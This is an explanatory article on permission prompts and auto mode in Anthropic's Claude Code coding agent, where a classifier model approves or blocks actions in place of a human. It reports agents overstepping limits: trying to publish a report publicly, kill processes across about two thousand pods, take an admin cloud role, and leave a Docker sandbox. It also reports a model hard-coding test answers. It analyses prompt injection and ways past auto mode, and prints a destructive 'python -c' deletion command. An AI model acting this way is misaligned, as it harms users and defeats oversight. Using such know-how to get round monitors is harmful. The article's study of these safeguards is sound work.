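# Cat Wu on autonomy and human approval in Claude Code

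## Cat Wu, Claude Code and approving each action by hand

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, an AI program that reads files, edits them and runs commands for a user. Anthropic released it as a research preview in February 2025, and Cat Wu led its product side until 30 October 2026. In a farewell post on X a few days later, she wrote that most people approved every prompt by hand at launch, but that the default is now "trusting Claude's judgment to auto-approve". The agent at first mostly answered questions and wrote tests, but by the time she left it was carrying out large code migrations and building new products, according to the summary of her post in 凤凰网's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code前负责人Cat Wu宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026).

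Wu was an engineer and then an investor before she joined Anthropic. According to 王 (2026), in *刚刚，Claude Code产品一姐加入OpenAI*, she studied computer science at Princeton, worked at YouTube, Scale AI and the start-up Dagster, and spent almost three years at the venture firm Index Ventures. She joined Anthropic in August 2024 as a product manager on the research side, when Claude Code was a small internal tool. Wu had it build a training environment for AI models, steered it for dozens of hours without writing any code herself, and got hooked, as she put it in the farewell post quoted in 信報's *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI*. Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, said in a 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Claude Code*, that he told his manager he wanted her for the team. In July 2025 both left for Anysphere, the company behind the rival coding tool Cursor, and Anthropic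 hired them back two weeks later. By 2026 the conference organiser AI Engineer listed her as head of product for Claude Code and product lead for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for work other than programming. She now leads product management for OpenAI's core products and says she wants to build agents there that leave users in control.

In the Latent Space interview, Wu said that she managed the product with "a pretty light touch", that most features began with an engineer who wanted them, and that a colleague named Robert was leading the work on permissions. Her remarks on permissions are therefore a product lead's account of her team's choices, not of a system she designed herself. She was already clear that Anthropic wanted its models to take on more and more complex tasks "with as much autonomy as possible".

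### What a coding agent can damage

Claude Code first ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The shell, the program that carries out those commands, normally runs them with the user's own permissions. An agent with shell access can therefore run tests and install libraries, but it can also delete a home directory, discard a day's unsaved work or send a file of passwords to a stranger's server.

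In the Latent Space interview, Cherny treated file edits and shell commands as different kinds of risk. With edits, he worried less about safety than about wasted effort, because a user who immediately notices the model going in the wrong direction loses far less work than one who notices ten minutes later. Shell commands worried him more. His example was `rm -rf /`, which tells the machine to delete all its files without asking for confirmation. He said Anthropic trains the model not to do this, but "these are non-deterministic systems", so the same request can produce different results, and he still wanted a person watching.

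He also described how an attacker could get in. The agent might fetch a web page that contains instructions addressed to it, follow them, and write malicious code to the disk without the user noticing. This is a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads to turn it against its user's wishes. It doesn't require a flaw in the user's computer. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text through the same channel and has to work out which to obey.

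Claude Code could cause trouble without any attacker. Wu said that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model of the time, was very persistent and took a user's goal so literally that it sometimes missed what the request implied. Cherny gave the classic example of someone asking the model to get a test to pass and finding, five minutes later, that it had hard-coded the expected answer. Wu added that long sessions caused another problem. Claude Code summarised a conversation when it grew too long, and after a few summaries the model might lose track of what the user had first told it. A user therefore couldn't rely on an early instruction such as "don't touch the database" throughout a long session.

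### Prompts, allow rules and the ways around them

Originally, Claude Code showed a permission prompt before it changed a file or ran a command that could do harm, and the user approved or refused that one action. As Wu described the system in 2025, the model could always read files, while users decided whether it could edit them or run tests. She called these three probably the safest actions. Users could allow or deny a long list of other actions in advance by writing a pattern for the command. Reading files without approval still carries some risk, because reading is how a prompt injection gets in. But the injected instruction does no damage until the agent writes, runs or sends something, which is when the permission prompts appeared.

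An allow rule is a pattern that lets a specified kind of action run without a prompt, and a set of these rules is an allowlist. How much protection remains depends on how the user writes the rule. For example, a developer on a JavaScript project who is tired of approving the test run can add the rule `Bash(npm test)`, where Bash is the name of the shell and `npm test` is the command that starts the project's tests. Claude Code then runs that command without asking, but still asks for approval before installing a package or deleting a folder.

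A colleague who works in Python has the same complaint and writes `Bash(python:*)`. The asterisk stands for anything at all, so the rule covers every command that begins with the word "python". He is thinking of his test script. But Python accepts a whole program on the command line, and a Python program can delete files, open network connections or pass a line of text back to the shell. His rule therefore also lets this through:

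`python -c "import os; os.system('rm -rf ~')"`

The command starts Python, which starts a shell, which erases his home directory. If the agent had tried to run `rm -rf ~` directly, he would have seen a prompt. Because a Python command can run any shell command this way, the prompts he has kept for other commands no longer protect him. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such rules, for Python or for the JavaScript interpreter Node, as "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every shell command.

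The narrow rule also has a weakness, because `npm test` runs whatever the project's test files contain, and the agent can edit those files. As long as each edit needs approval, the developer sees the new code before it runs. If she also allows edits without approval, two settings that each seem modest together let the agent write code and run it as a test without anyone having looked at it.

Within months of launch, Anthropic shipped auto-accept mode, which lets Claude Code edit files without asking about each edit. Wu told Latent Space that the idea came from users. Many said that Claude Code could figure things out and that they had come to trust it a lot, so they wanted it to edit files and run tests by itself while they were away. Cherny used the mode selectively, switching it on when Claude was writing tests and letting it keep going until they passed, because he regarded that as pretty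 safe. Wu's account doesn't show whether users' trust was well placed, and at that date neither she nor Cherny offered a measurement of how often unattended edits went wrong.

Bypass mode is the most permissive setting and turns off all permission prompts. The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag starts this mode, which programmers commonly call YOLO mode.

The team was stricter about web access in the same months. Wu said users had often asked for web access, and the team worked with Anthropic's lawyers to make it as secure as they could. Claude Code would fetch an address only if the user had supplied it, in a message or in the project's standing instructions, or if a page it had already fetched mentioned it. Wu said the purpose was to make business customers comfortable. If an agent can invent addresses, an attacker can trick it into visiting his site at an address with a stolen password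 added to the end, then read the password in the site's logs. The restriction keeps the agent from composing such an address. Allowing addresses mentioned on fetched pages is looser, since a hostile page can still lead the agent to another hostile page.

### When nobody is there to answer

Claude Code also had a non-interactive mode for scripts and automated jobs, where no one was present to answer permission prompts. Wu said companies were already using this mode on a large scale. Some had hundreds of thousands of tests, many out of date or unreliable, and had Claude Code go through them one by one to decide which to repair and which to drop.

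Wu and Cherny gave different but compatible advice about this mode. Cherny's was about permissions. He said the mode worked best for jobs that only read, such as a checker that reports problems without fixing them, or a script that drafts release notes from the history of changes. For jobs that write, he recommended passing a very specific list of allowed tools on the command line, such as `git status` or `git diff`, which report on the state of the code, rather than allowing the whole shell. He called this "pre-accepting". The user makes the same decisions as before, but earlier and without seeing the particular command.

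Wu advised starting with one test rather than 100,000, seeing whether the agent behaves reasonably, and adjusting the instructions. She said to then try ten, look for patterns in the failures, and expand gradually. This method checks the agent's results, whereas the approval prompt checked its actions, so it catches different faults. Ten good results are some evidence that the instructions are clear, but they reveal little about the risk of a rare destructive command or of an injection planted in one file out of 100,000.

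For that sort of risk, Cherny preferred a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. He said Claude Code would ideally always run inside a container made with Docker, a widely used program for isolating software from the rest of a machine. The agent could then act freely, and the user could save the container's state and restore it after a mistake. But he said setting up a container for everything "is just like a lot of work" and most people weren't going to do it, so he wanted a way to get part of the benefit without that work.

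A story from Alessio Fanelli, one of the interviewers, shows another weakness. He kept his coding agent inside Docker by having it put a Docker command in front of everything it ran. One day the Docker server was not running, and the agent proposed to run the command outside the container. Fanelli happened to be watching and stopped it. His sandbox worked only if the agent followed his instruction, and the agent could ignore it when it got in the way of the task. An operating system can enforce a boundary without the agent's cooperation.

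### Refusal as a way of steering

By July 2026, Wu was speaking of approving each action by hand as something from the past. She recalled the first version of Claude Code in an onstage interview that month, which the programmer Simon Willison published as an edited transcript, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). She had to watch that version closely. "I would read every permission prompt extremely carefully", she said, and she often answered no. She then usually asked the model whether it had checked one file or another.

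Wu refused these actions mainly to correct the model when its next step showed that it had misunderstood something, and security had little to do with it. Cherny had made the same point in 2025 about catching a wrong turn early. Wu thought the practice could fade because, in her telling, each new generation of models needed less correction, so people could hand over more of the routine work. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the team, said beside her that he could no longer even remember pressing "yes" and "allow". If models need less correction, that is a good reason to stop using the prompt to steer them. But the prompt is also a defence against injected instructions, and that defence is still needed when models get better at programming.

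In the same conversation, Willison asked why Claude Code had a separate tool for editing files when the model could change them through the shell. Wu said the tool was there for the approval screen. Shell commands can change files in so many ways that a program can't reliably tell from a command's text which file will change or how. A call to the edit tool always means an edit, so Claude Code can show the user the proposed change with an approval question underneath. By Willison's account, Wu said the team had kept the tool because new users still liked this. For people who had moved to auto mode, where an automated check replaces manual approval, she thought the team could probably remove the tool "and be totally fine".

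### What the approval figures can prove

In 2025, Wu read every permission prompt. Anthropic published figures on how users responded to prompts in August 2026, in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, so it was arguing for a change when it chose them. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, the outlines of intended work that Claude presents before starting. Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people were clicking through by reflex, worn down by dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, though it conceded that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

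That concession matters because an approval rate doesn't measure whether people notice dangerous commands. Imagine 1,000 prompts, five of which would do real harm. A careful user refuses those five, and another 25 because she wants the work done differently, as Wu did. A careless user refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the careful user stops all five harmful commands, while the careless user most likely stops none. Testing whether people notice a dangerous command requires showing them one, as Anthropic did in a study with 1,053 paid testers.

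The comparison with plans shows that Claude Code's users are willing to say no, so the 97% does not come from a general reluctance to refuse. But a plan gives users more to object to than a request to list the files in a folder. It arrives before any work has been done, it is written in prose, and a user may reject it over a matter of taste or because it reminds her of something she forgot to ask for. The gap between 39% and 3% is therefore consistent with people having stopped reading prompts, but also with most prompts being routine.

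The settings files are better evidence, because they record what people chose when they had time to choose. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by hand, and Anthropic reported that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules such as `Bash(python:*)`. If those are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, then nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that amounts to no check, and few kept to narrow rules such as one for `npm test`. If they are shares of the rule-writers only, about half of them still wrote a rule that amounts to no check. Some of these people surely did not realise what they had permitted, since the Python rule looks reasonable.

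Other users knowingly skipped approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Even Willison, who has long warned about prompt injection, told Wu on stage that he still mostly ran Claude Code in YOLO mode and felt "incredibly guilty about it". Such sessions have no approval prompts, so a comparison between an automated check and human approval has to account for the many users who were already working without human approval.

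## Letting an automated check approve actions: auto mode

At the start of 2026, a Claude Code user who wanted to leave the agent alone with a large task had two poor choices. If she kept the permission prompts, the agent might stop at an early shell command and wait until she came back. She could instead start it in bypass mode, but then nothing would stop a mistaken command from damaging her files. Allow rules helped only with the commands she could foresee. Anthropic introduced auto mode, a new permission mode, as "a middle path" in its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (24 March 2026). A second AI model, the classifier, reviews risky actions before they run and approves or blocks each one in the user's place.

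Wu recommended auto mode on stage in July 2026, after Willison admitted to working in bypass mode and asked what Anthropic advised its own staff. "Why not auto mode?" she replied. She said that "almost every single person" at Anthropic used it, that staff had had it since January, and that it was the best way to do long-running work safely in Claude Code. Willison was surprised that it also approved or denied network requests from inside a sandbox, and Wu said it handled any permission prompt the user would otherwise see. He had been defaulting to auto mode for about three weeks by then, but said he didn't understand it well enough to know how safe it was.

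Auto mode's popularity among staff is only limited evidence in its favor. Anthropic reported in August that auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside the company, so some employees may use it only because they never changed the setting. Their use does show that Anthropic runs its own code and infrastructure under the check it offers customers, and that a large group of engineers can tolerate working with it every day. Wu's argument about long tasks doesn't depend on how many employees use auto mode. A person can't approve each command when an agent works through the night, so the commands must either go through an automated check or run unchecked.

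### What passes, what the classifier reviews and what still reaches the user

Claude Code checks the user's rules first. According to Anthropic's user documentation, a deny rule blocks a matching action in every mode. An ask rule, which names actions the user always wants to decide on herself, still prompts her in auto mode. A narrow allow rule such as `Bash(npm test)` still lets that command run.

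In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, since commands could otherwise skip the classifier. That includes `Bash(*)` and the Python developer's `Bash(python:*)`, so the command that would have erased his home directory now goes to the classifier. His settings file stays unchanged, and the rule applies again as soon as he leaves auto mode.

Claude normally reads files and edits files in the project folder without review. But the first time it tries to read a file outside that folder with its file tools, the user gets a prompt and can block all such reads from then on. Edits to protected files go to the classifier even inside the project. These files include git's own records, shell startup scripts, and most of Claude Code's own settings, all of which can affect what runs later. According to Anthropic's changelog, a 23 September change made shell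 commands that only read wait for review too when the company's servers carry it out.

Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier. By default it blocks production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, scripts that Claude downloads and runs in one step, and merges of pull requests that no human has approved. It lets Claude install the libraries a project already declares, fetch web pages, and delete jobs that Claude started earlier in the session. If routine work keeps getting blocked, an administrator can list the company's own repositories and services as trusted.

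Auto mode also works alongside a sandbox, which Cherny had wanted for every session in 2025. The operating system limits what commands in Claude Code's sandbox can access, and by default they can't use the network. When a command needs the network, Claude names the sites the command has to reach, and the classifier reviews the list and the command to judge whether an exception makes sense for the task. If the classifier approves, those sites open for that command only.

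When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. The user sees a notification and can open a list of recent blocks, where she can approve the action so that Claude may try it again. She can also approve it in conversation, but she has to be specific. For example, a force push overwrites the shared history of a branch, which is a separate line of work in the code. To approve one, she must name the branch, because saying "you can force-push" isn't enough. Her approval normally covers only that one push.

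If the automated check keeps blocking actions, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to ordinary permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. When a script runs unattended, there is usually nobody to prompt, so the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues with the rest of the job.

Anthropic designed the classifier to block some actions even when the user has approved them in the conversation. One is data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. An organisation can add other actions for the classifier to always block.

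By default, Claude Code asks the user about any command it recognises as one that would delete the whole disk, the home directory or the project folder, so Cherny's old example, `rm -rf /`, doesn't go to the classifier. In a terminal, the user has two minutes to respond before Claude Code refuses the command and continues the session. Even bypass mode now asks about these deletions unless the user has separately turned that prompt off. Auto mode therefore still leaves a few prompts to the user, and Wu's statement that it handles any of them is slightly too broad for the current product.

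### One session, from an edit to a push

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug that shows every delivery a day late. Claude changes the function that calculates the date. The file is in her project folder, so the edit goes through without a check, and she'll see it later in her editor. Claude then runs `npm test`. She still has an allow rule for that command from when she approved everything by hand, so it also runs without a check. If she wants the classifier to check the command, she can delete the rule.

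The tests pass, and Claude tries to push the fix to GitHub, the site that holds the team's shared copy of the code. Whether it should depends on what the user has said. Thariq Shihipar, who gave this example in the conversation with Willison, said that nobody wants to grant permission to push all the time, but a user who writes "push this to GitHub" expects it to happen, and one who writes "don't push" expects a refusal. Auto mode is meant to follow both instructions. Shihipar often sees the refusal, because Claude, in trying to be helpful, tries to do something he had told it not to do.

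An allow rule for `git push` approves the push whether she wants the fix published or wants to look it over first. Claude Code applies her rules before it consults the classifier, so she shouldn't keep that rule if she means to rely on saying "don't push". A limit she sets in conversation holds until she lifts it in a later message. If she wrote "wait until I review before deploying", Claude can't lift the limit by deciding that she has reviewed enough.

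If she says nothing about pushing, the classifier allows a push to most branches of the repository she is working in, including the main one, as long as nothing in the push breaks another rule, according to Anthropic's documentation. Someone who heard only Shihipar's two examples might expect the classifier to block a push she hadn't mentioned. If she wants Claude to push only with her approval, she can write an ask rule for `git push`, which brings back the prompt for that command alone. Anthropic recommends a deny rule if she wants a guarantee that Claude won't push.

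### Three actions stopped inside Anthropic

In its August announcement, Anthropic described three actions that auto mode had stopped in the company's own work. In one, Claude tried and failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt, and the user had to say what should happen next.

In the largest case, during a long-running session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the small units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

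In the remaining case, the request was for read-only access to billing information, but Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. Anthropic says that in all three cases Claude either found a safer approach or checked with the user.

Anthropic's account mentions no attacker in any of these cases. Claude was pursuing a legitimate task and went beyond what the user wanted. Wu described a similar problem with Sonnet 3.7, which used to take goals too literally, but by 2026 the agent had access to a computing cluster. The billing case also shows how a tired user might approve the wrong command, since one that grants the wrong role can look almost identical to one that grants the right role.

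But Anthropic chose these examples and didn't report how many harmful actions got through over the same period. The examples show what kind of mistake auto mode can stop, but give little evidence of how often it does. At Gusto, a payroll company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic took this as evidence that the classifier was useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the percentage doesn't distinguish any blocks that prevented damage from any that stopped something harmless.

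### Switching modes and pinning a default

Auto mode is one of six permission modes. The table is based on a September version of Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*. Manual mode is the original system of permission prompts.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Suggested use |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work |
| Auto-accept ("accept edits") | Reading, editing and common file commands | Code the user is reviewing as it develops |
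| Plan | Reading, plus commands the classifier approves | Exploring a codebase before changing it |
| Auto | Everything, with background checks | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only tools the user approved in advance | Automated jobs with a fixed list of commands |
| Bypass | Everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

"Don't ask" mode turns Cherny's advice about pre-accepting tools into a setting: Claude Code refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt.

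In a terminal, Shift+Tab moves from one mode to the next, and a line at the bottom of the screen shows which mode is active. Pressing it once in auto mode switches to manual mode. In the VS Code editor, the user changes modes by clicking the mode's name below the message box. Starting Claude Code with the `--permission-mode` flag sets the mode for one session, while `permissions.defaultMode` in the user's personal settings file sets the default for every terminal session on her machine. The value for manual mode is `default` or, more recently, `manual`.

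A project's shared settings file can make its terminal sessions start in manual mode but not in auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded repository can't remove the prompts through that setting. Administrators can set a default mode for a whole organisation and still let people switch, or they can remove auto mode by setting `disableAutoMode`.

### From internal tool to default

Anthropic's staff had used auto mode for about two months when the research preview opened on 24 March 2026. At first only the Team plan had access, with Enterprise and API customers due to follow within days, and developers had to turn it on themselves. Anthropic extended it to the cheaper Pro plan in the week of 18 May, and in the first week of June to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services, who also had to opt in. Auto mode became generally available to all users on 10 July.

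On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA* for the technology site 9to5Mac. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic had also stopped charging subscribers on these plans for the extra text that the classifier processes, which removed one reason to turn auto mode off.

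Enterprise and API customers had to opt in for a few weeks longer, to give their administrators time to review the change. According to Anthropic's changelog, auto mode became the default on third-party cloud services on 25 September and on every remaining plan and provider on 28 September. So as of early December 2026, it is the built-in default on Enterprise plans and API accounts too, for people working in a terminal or VS Code with an up-to-date version. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data, and on older models that don't support auto mode.

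On 29 September Anthropic made some unattended scripts start in auto mode when nobody had chosen a mode. In current versions they start in manual mode, where Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the script's owner has arranged for it. A team that wants auto mode for an overnight job therefore has to select it explicitly.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default outside Claude Code. The change would apply from the following week to new sessions in most Claude apps, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic gave no date for Enterprise customers of those apps, but promised to email administrators before any change.

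### Do people get more done?

Anthropic's customers use auto mode for the kind of work Wu had in mind. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight that return finished pull requests by morning for people to look at. A team at Adobe uses it to build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers then review the results.

Anthropic reported that among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. It didn't say exactly whom it compared them with. If the comparison is with people who don't use auto mode, the difference could have existed before auto mode was introduced. For example, a company's keenest Claude Code users might already have shipped ten pull requests a week while their colleagues shipped eight. If the keen users then turned on auto mode, auto mode users would ship 25% more even if it changed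 nothing about their work.

Comparing the same people before and after would remove that problem but introduce another, because the models improved over the same months, from Opus 4.6 at the launch to Opus 5 by August. Pull requests also vary in how much work they contain, so an agent that splits one change into three raises the count without adding anything to the product.

Ending the wait for approvals probably makes some difference, at least on long tasks. The staggered rollout offers a better way to measure it. For about six weeks, Team sessions started in auto mode by default while Enterprise sessions did not. If output rose faster in the Team group over those weeks, the default would be a much more likely cause, since users hadn't chosen when it changed. The 25% figure was published a week before that period began, so it can't include data from this comparison.

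### Where Anthropic still wants a person

Anthropic became more confident in auto mode during 2026. At the launch in March, it recommended using the mode in isolated environments, much as it did for bypass mode. By September, its documentation did not require isolation and treated a sandbox or container as an extra layer of defence.

In announcing auto mode as the default, Anthropic wrote that a classification-based system "does not eliminate risk" and still recommended that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The documentation likewise advises against treating auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

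A team can follow this advice and still use auto mode for everything else. For example, many companies manage their servers with a program called Terraform, whose command `terraform apply` puts changes into effect. If a team sets an ask rule for that command, Claude can write and test the configuration on its own, but a person has to approve the command before it changes the live system.

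## Is auto mode safer than a person approving each command?

When Willison raised prompt injection on stage in July 2026, Wu told him that Anthropic had commissioned many red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and had dealt with every issue they found. "We've pretty much mitigated every attack", she said. Willison replied that this was a big claim, and Wu narrowed it, saying in his transcript that auto mode doesn't catch everything, but that for the main risks, such as prompt injection and data exfiltration, the danger is "far lower than the average human reviewer". She promised that Anthropic would publish its evidence within weeks.

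Her first statement is about whether attacks still get through. Her second compares auto mode with a person approving each command. People may be bad at catching attacks, so the second statement could be true even if the first is false. Anthropic published its evidence on 7 August in the post that announced auto mode as the default.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands.

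The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, the testers and auto mode both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither stopped 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
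| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person had also reviewed the commands that auto mode let through in this study, the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%. At their usual rate they would have caught about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

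The testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This supports Wu's case for using auto mode on long tasks. But fatigue explains only some of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

An agent that never waits for approval also gets more done, so it has more chances to do damage. The testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did (910 against 116). If those rates held in real work, auto mode would let through more dangerous commands than manual approval only if its agent attempted about eight times as many.

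Auto mode could get a high catch rate by blocking everything, and the study didn't report how often it blocked harmless commands. The best available figure is from March, when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. Anthropic has changed the classifier since then, but if the rate is still close to 0.4%, the 89% catch rate doesn't come from indiscriminate blocking.

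### How good is the average reviewer?

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk. A developer may read a command more closely when it would run on her own database. But the testers knew that someone was judging their work, which should have made them more careful. The study can't show which effect was larger.

It also can't show how well careful reviewers do. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% could mean that about one person in seven reads every prompt, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. A team of people who read every prompt would have good reason to keep the prompts. In March, after finding that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

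It is hard to know how carefully one reviews permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practitioners, and 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026; the first author is Yinan Wu, not Cat Wu) asked 203 developers about particular kinds of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did the same. An engineer who reviews code carefully therefore may not be as careful with permission requests.

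People catch more unsafe actions when the approval prompt gives them more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge actions proposed by an AI agent. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe ones. That fell to 32.5% when the screen also showed the exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, and to 24.2% when it connected those facts into a statement of what the action would do. The difference between 32.5% and 24.2% was too uncertain to establish that the statement itself helped. People also took about twice as long to answer the more detailed prompts and refused slightly more harmless actions.

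These volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers, but they had only 12 actions to judge, and half were unsafe. A developer may go for days without seeing a dangerous command. The results show that the performance of "the average human reviewer" varies, but they don't establish a catch rate for Claude Code. Anthropic compared auto mode with people using its existing prompts, and better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

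Another possible remedy is to show people fewer prompts so that they pay more attention to each. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something close to this with people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In another group, a model handled eight of the permitted actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the person. That group blocked 53.9%.

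So cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 brought no improvement. The session was probably too short for much fatigue to build up, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit over a long working day. Some of the overreach was also mild enough for a reasonable person to welcome it. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, the live database that a company's service depends on.

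Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. Unlike the controlled study, this comparison involves real projects and harm that the agent itself caused.

However, both figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the pipeline flagged 100 out of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 out of 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those ran longer. At Anthropic's rates, about six of the manual sessions and seven of the auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would look much safer among flagged sessions but be slightly worse overall. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates needed to compare the two modes across all sessions.

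Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation suggests manual mode for sensitive work, so manual users may have been closer to production systems, where a mistake does more damage. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. More cautious people may also prefer manual mode, which would make it look better than it is. Anthropic also did not report a figure for bypass mode, so people who use that mode can't see how much harm auto mode prevents compared with no check at all.

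The model that graded the sessions may also have made mistakes, but these would produce a false gap only if they favored one mode over the other. The production data are consistent with the controlled study, but would be weak evidence on their own.

### Prompt injection and other attacks

Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times against each model, making 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. With auto mode on, no attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

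Almost none of the attacks succeeded without auto mode either. In bypass mode, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which leaves auto mode almost nothing to improve on. The result is much better evidence of how well the models resist these attacks than of how well the classifier works.

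The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show more clearly what an automated check can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model ran without approvals and 5.83% of the time when OpenAI's own automated reviewer was on. The reduction is large, but it comes from a different company's check, and OpenAI released a new version of that check shortly before Anthropic published.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attempts repeated only 72 scenarios. If 4% of all such scenarios could beat auto mode, a random set of 72 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. The test had no human reviewers. Wu named prompt injection in particular when she compared auto mode with the average reviewer, but Anthropic published no direct comparison with people for that risk. Her claim is still plausible, since people who approve clearly dangerous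 commands would probably approve many that an attacker had planted.

Her earlier remark about mitigating every attack is harder to defend. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted deliberately hard attacks in records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it still missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%.

On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, his main version succeeded in three of five runs, and a second version succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger cautioned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate, but they show that a skilled attacker could get through repeatedly. Willison (2026) reported the next day that in a few runs Claude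 noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

Willison first called this a prompt injection, but corrected himself after a reader pointed out that Claude hadn't followed any hidden instructions. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result. It shows that Anthropic's testers hadn't found every attack that worked, but not that Wu was wrong about the problems they had found by July.

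Auto mode had mixed results in an independent benchmark in October. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 682 tasks in which a coding agent could cause harm, and 14.8% ended in harm. On a second set of 102 dangerous tasks, designed to defeat such checks, the rate was 62.7%. The researchers' own check, using the same models, lowered the rates to 10.0% and 6.9%. The agent and the classifier both ran on models from other companies, so these aren't failure rates for the product Anthropic sells. The benchmark also didn't test human approval, but it shows that auto mode's design has considerable room for improvement.

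### Willison's case for a sandbox

On the day auto mode launched, Willison (2026) wrote that he was unconvinced by prompt injection defences that rely on AI, because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted coding agents to run in a sandbox by default, with firm limits on file access and network connections.

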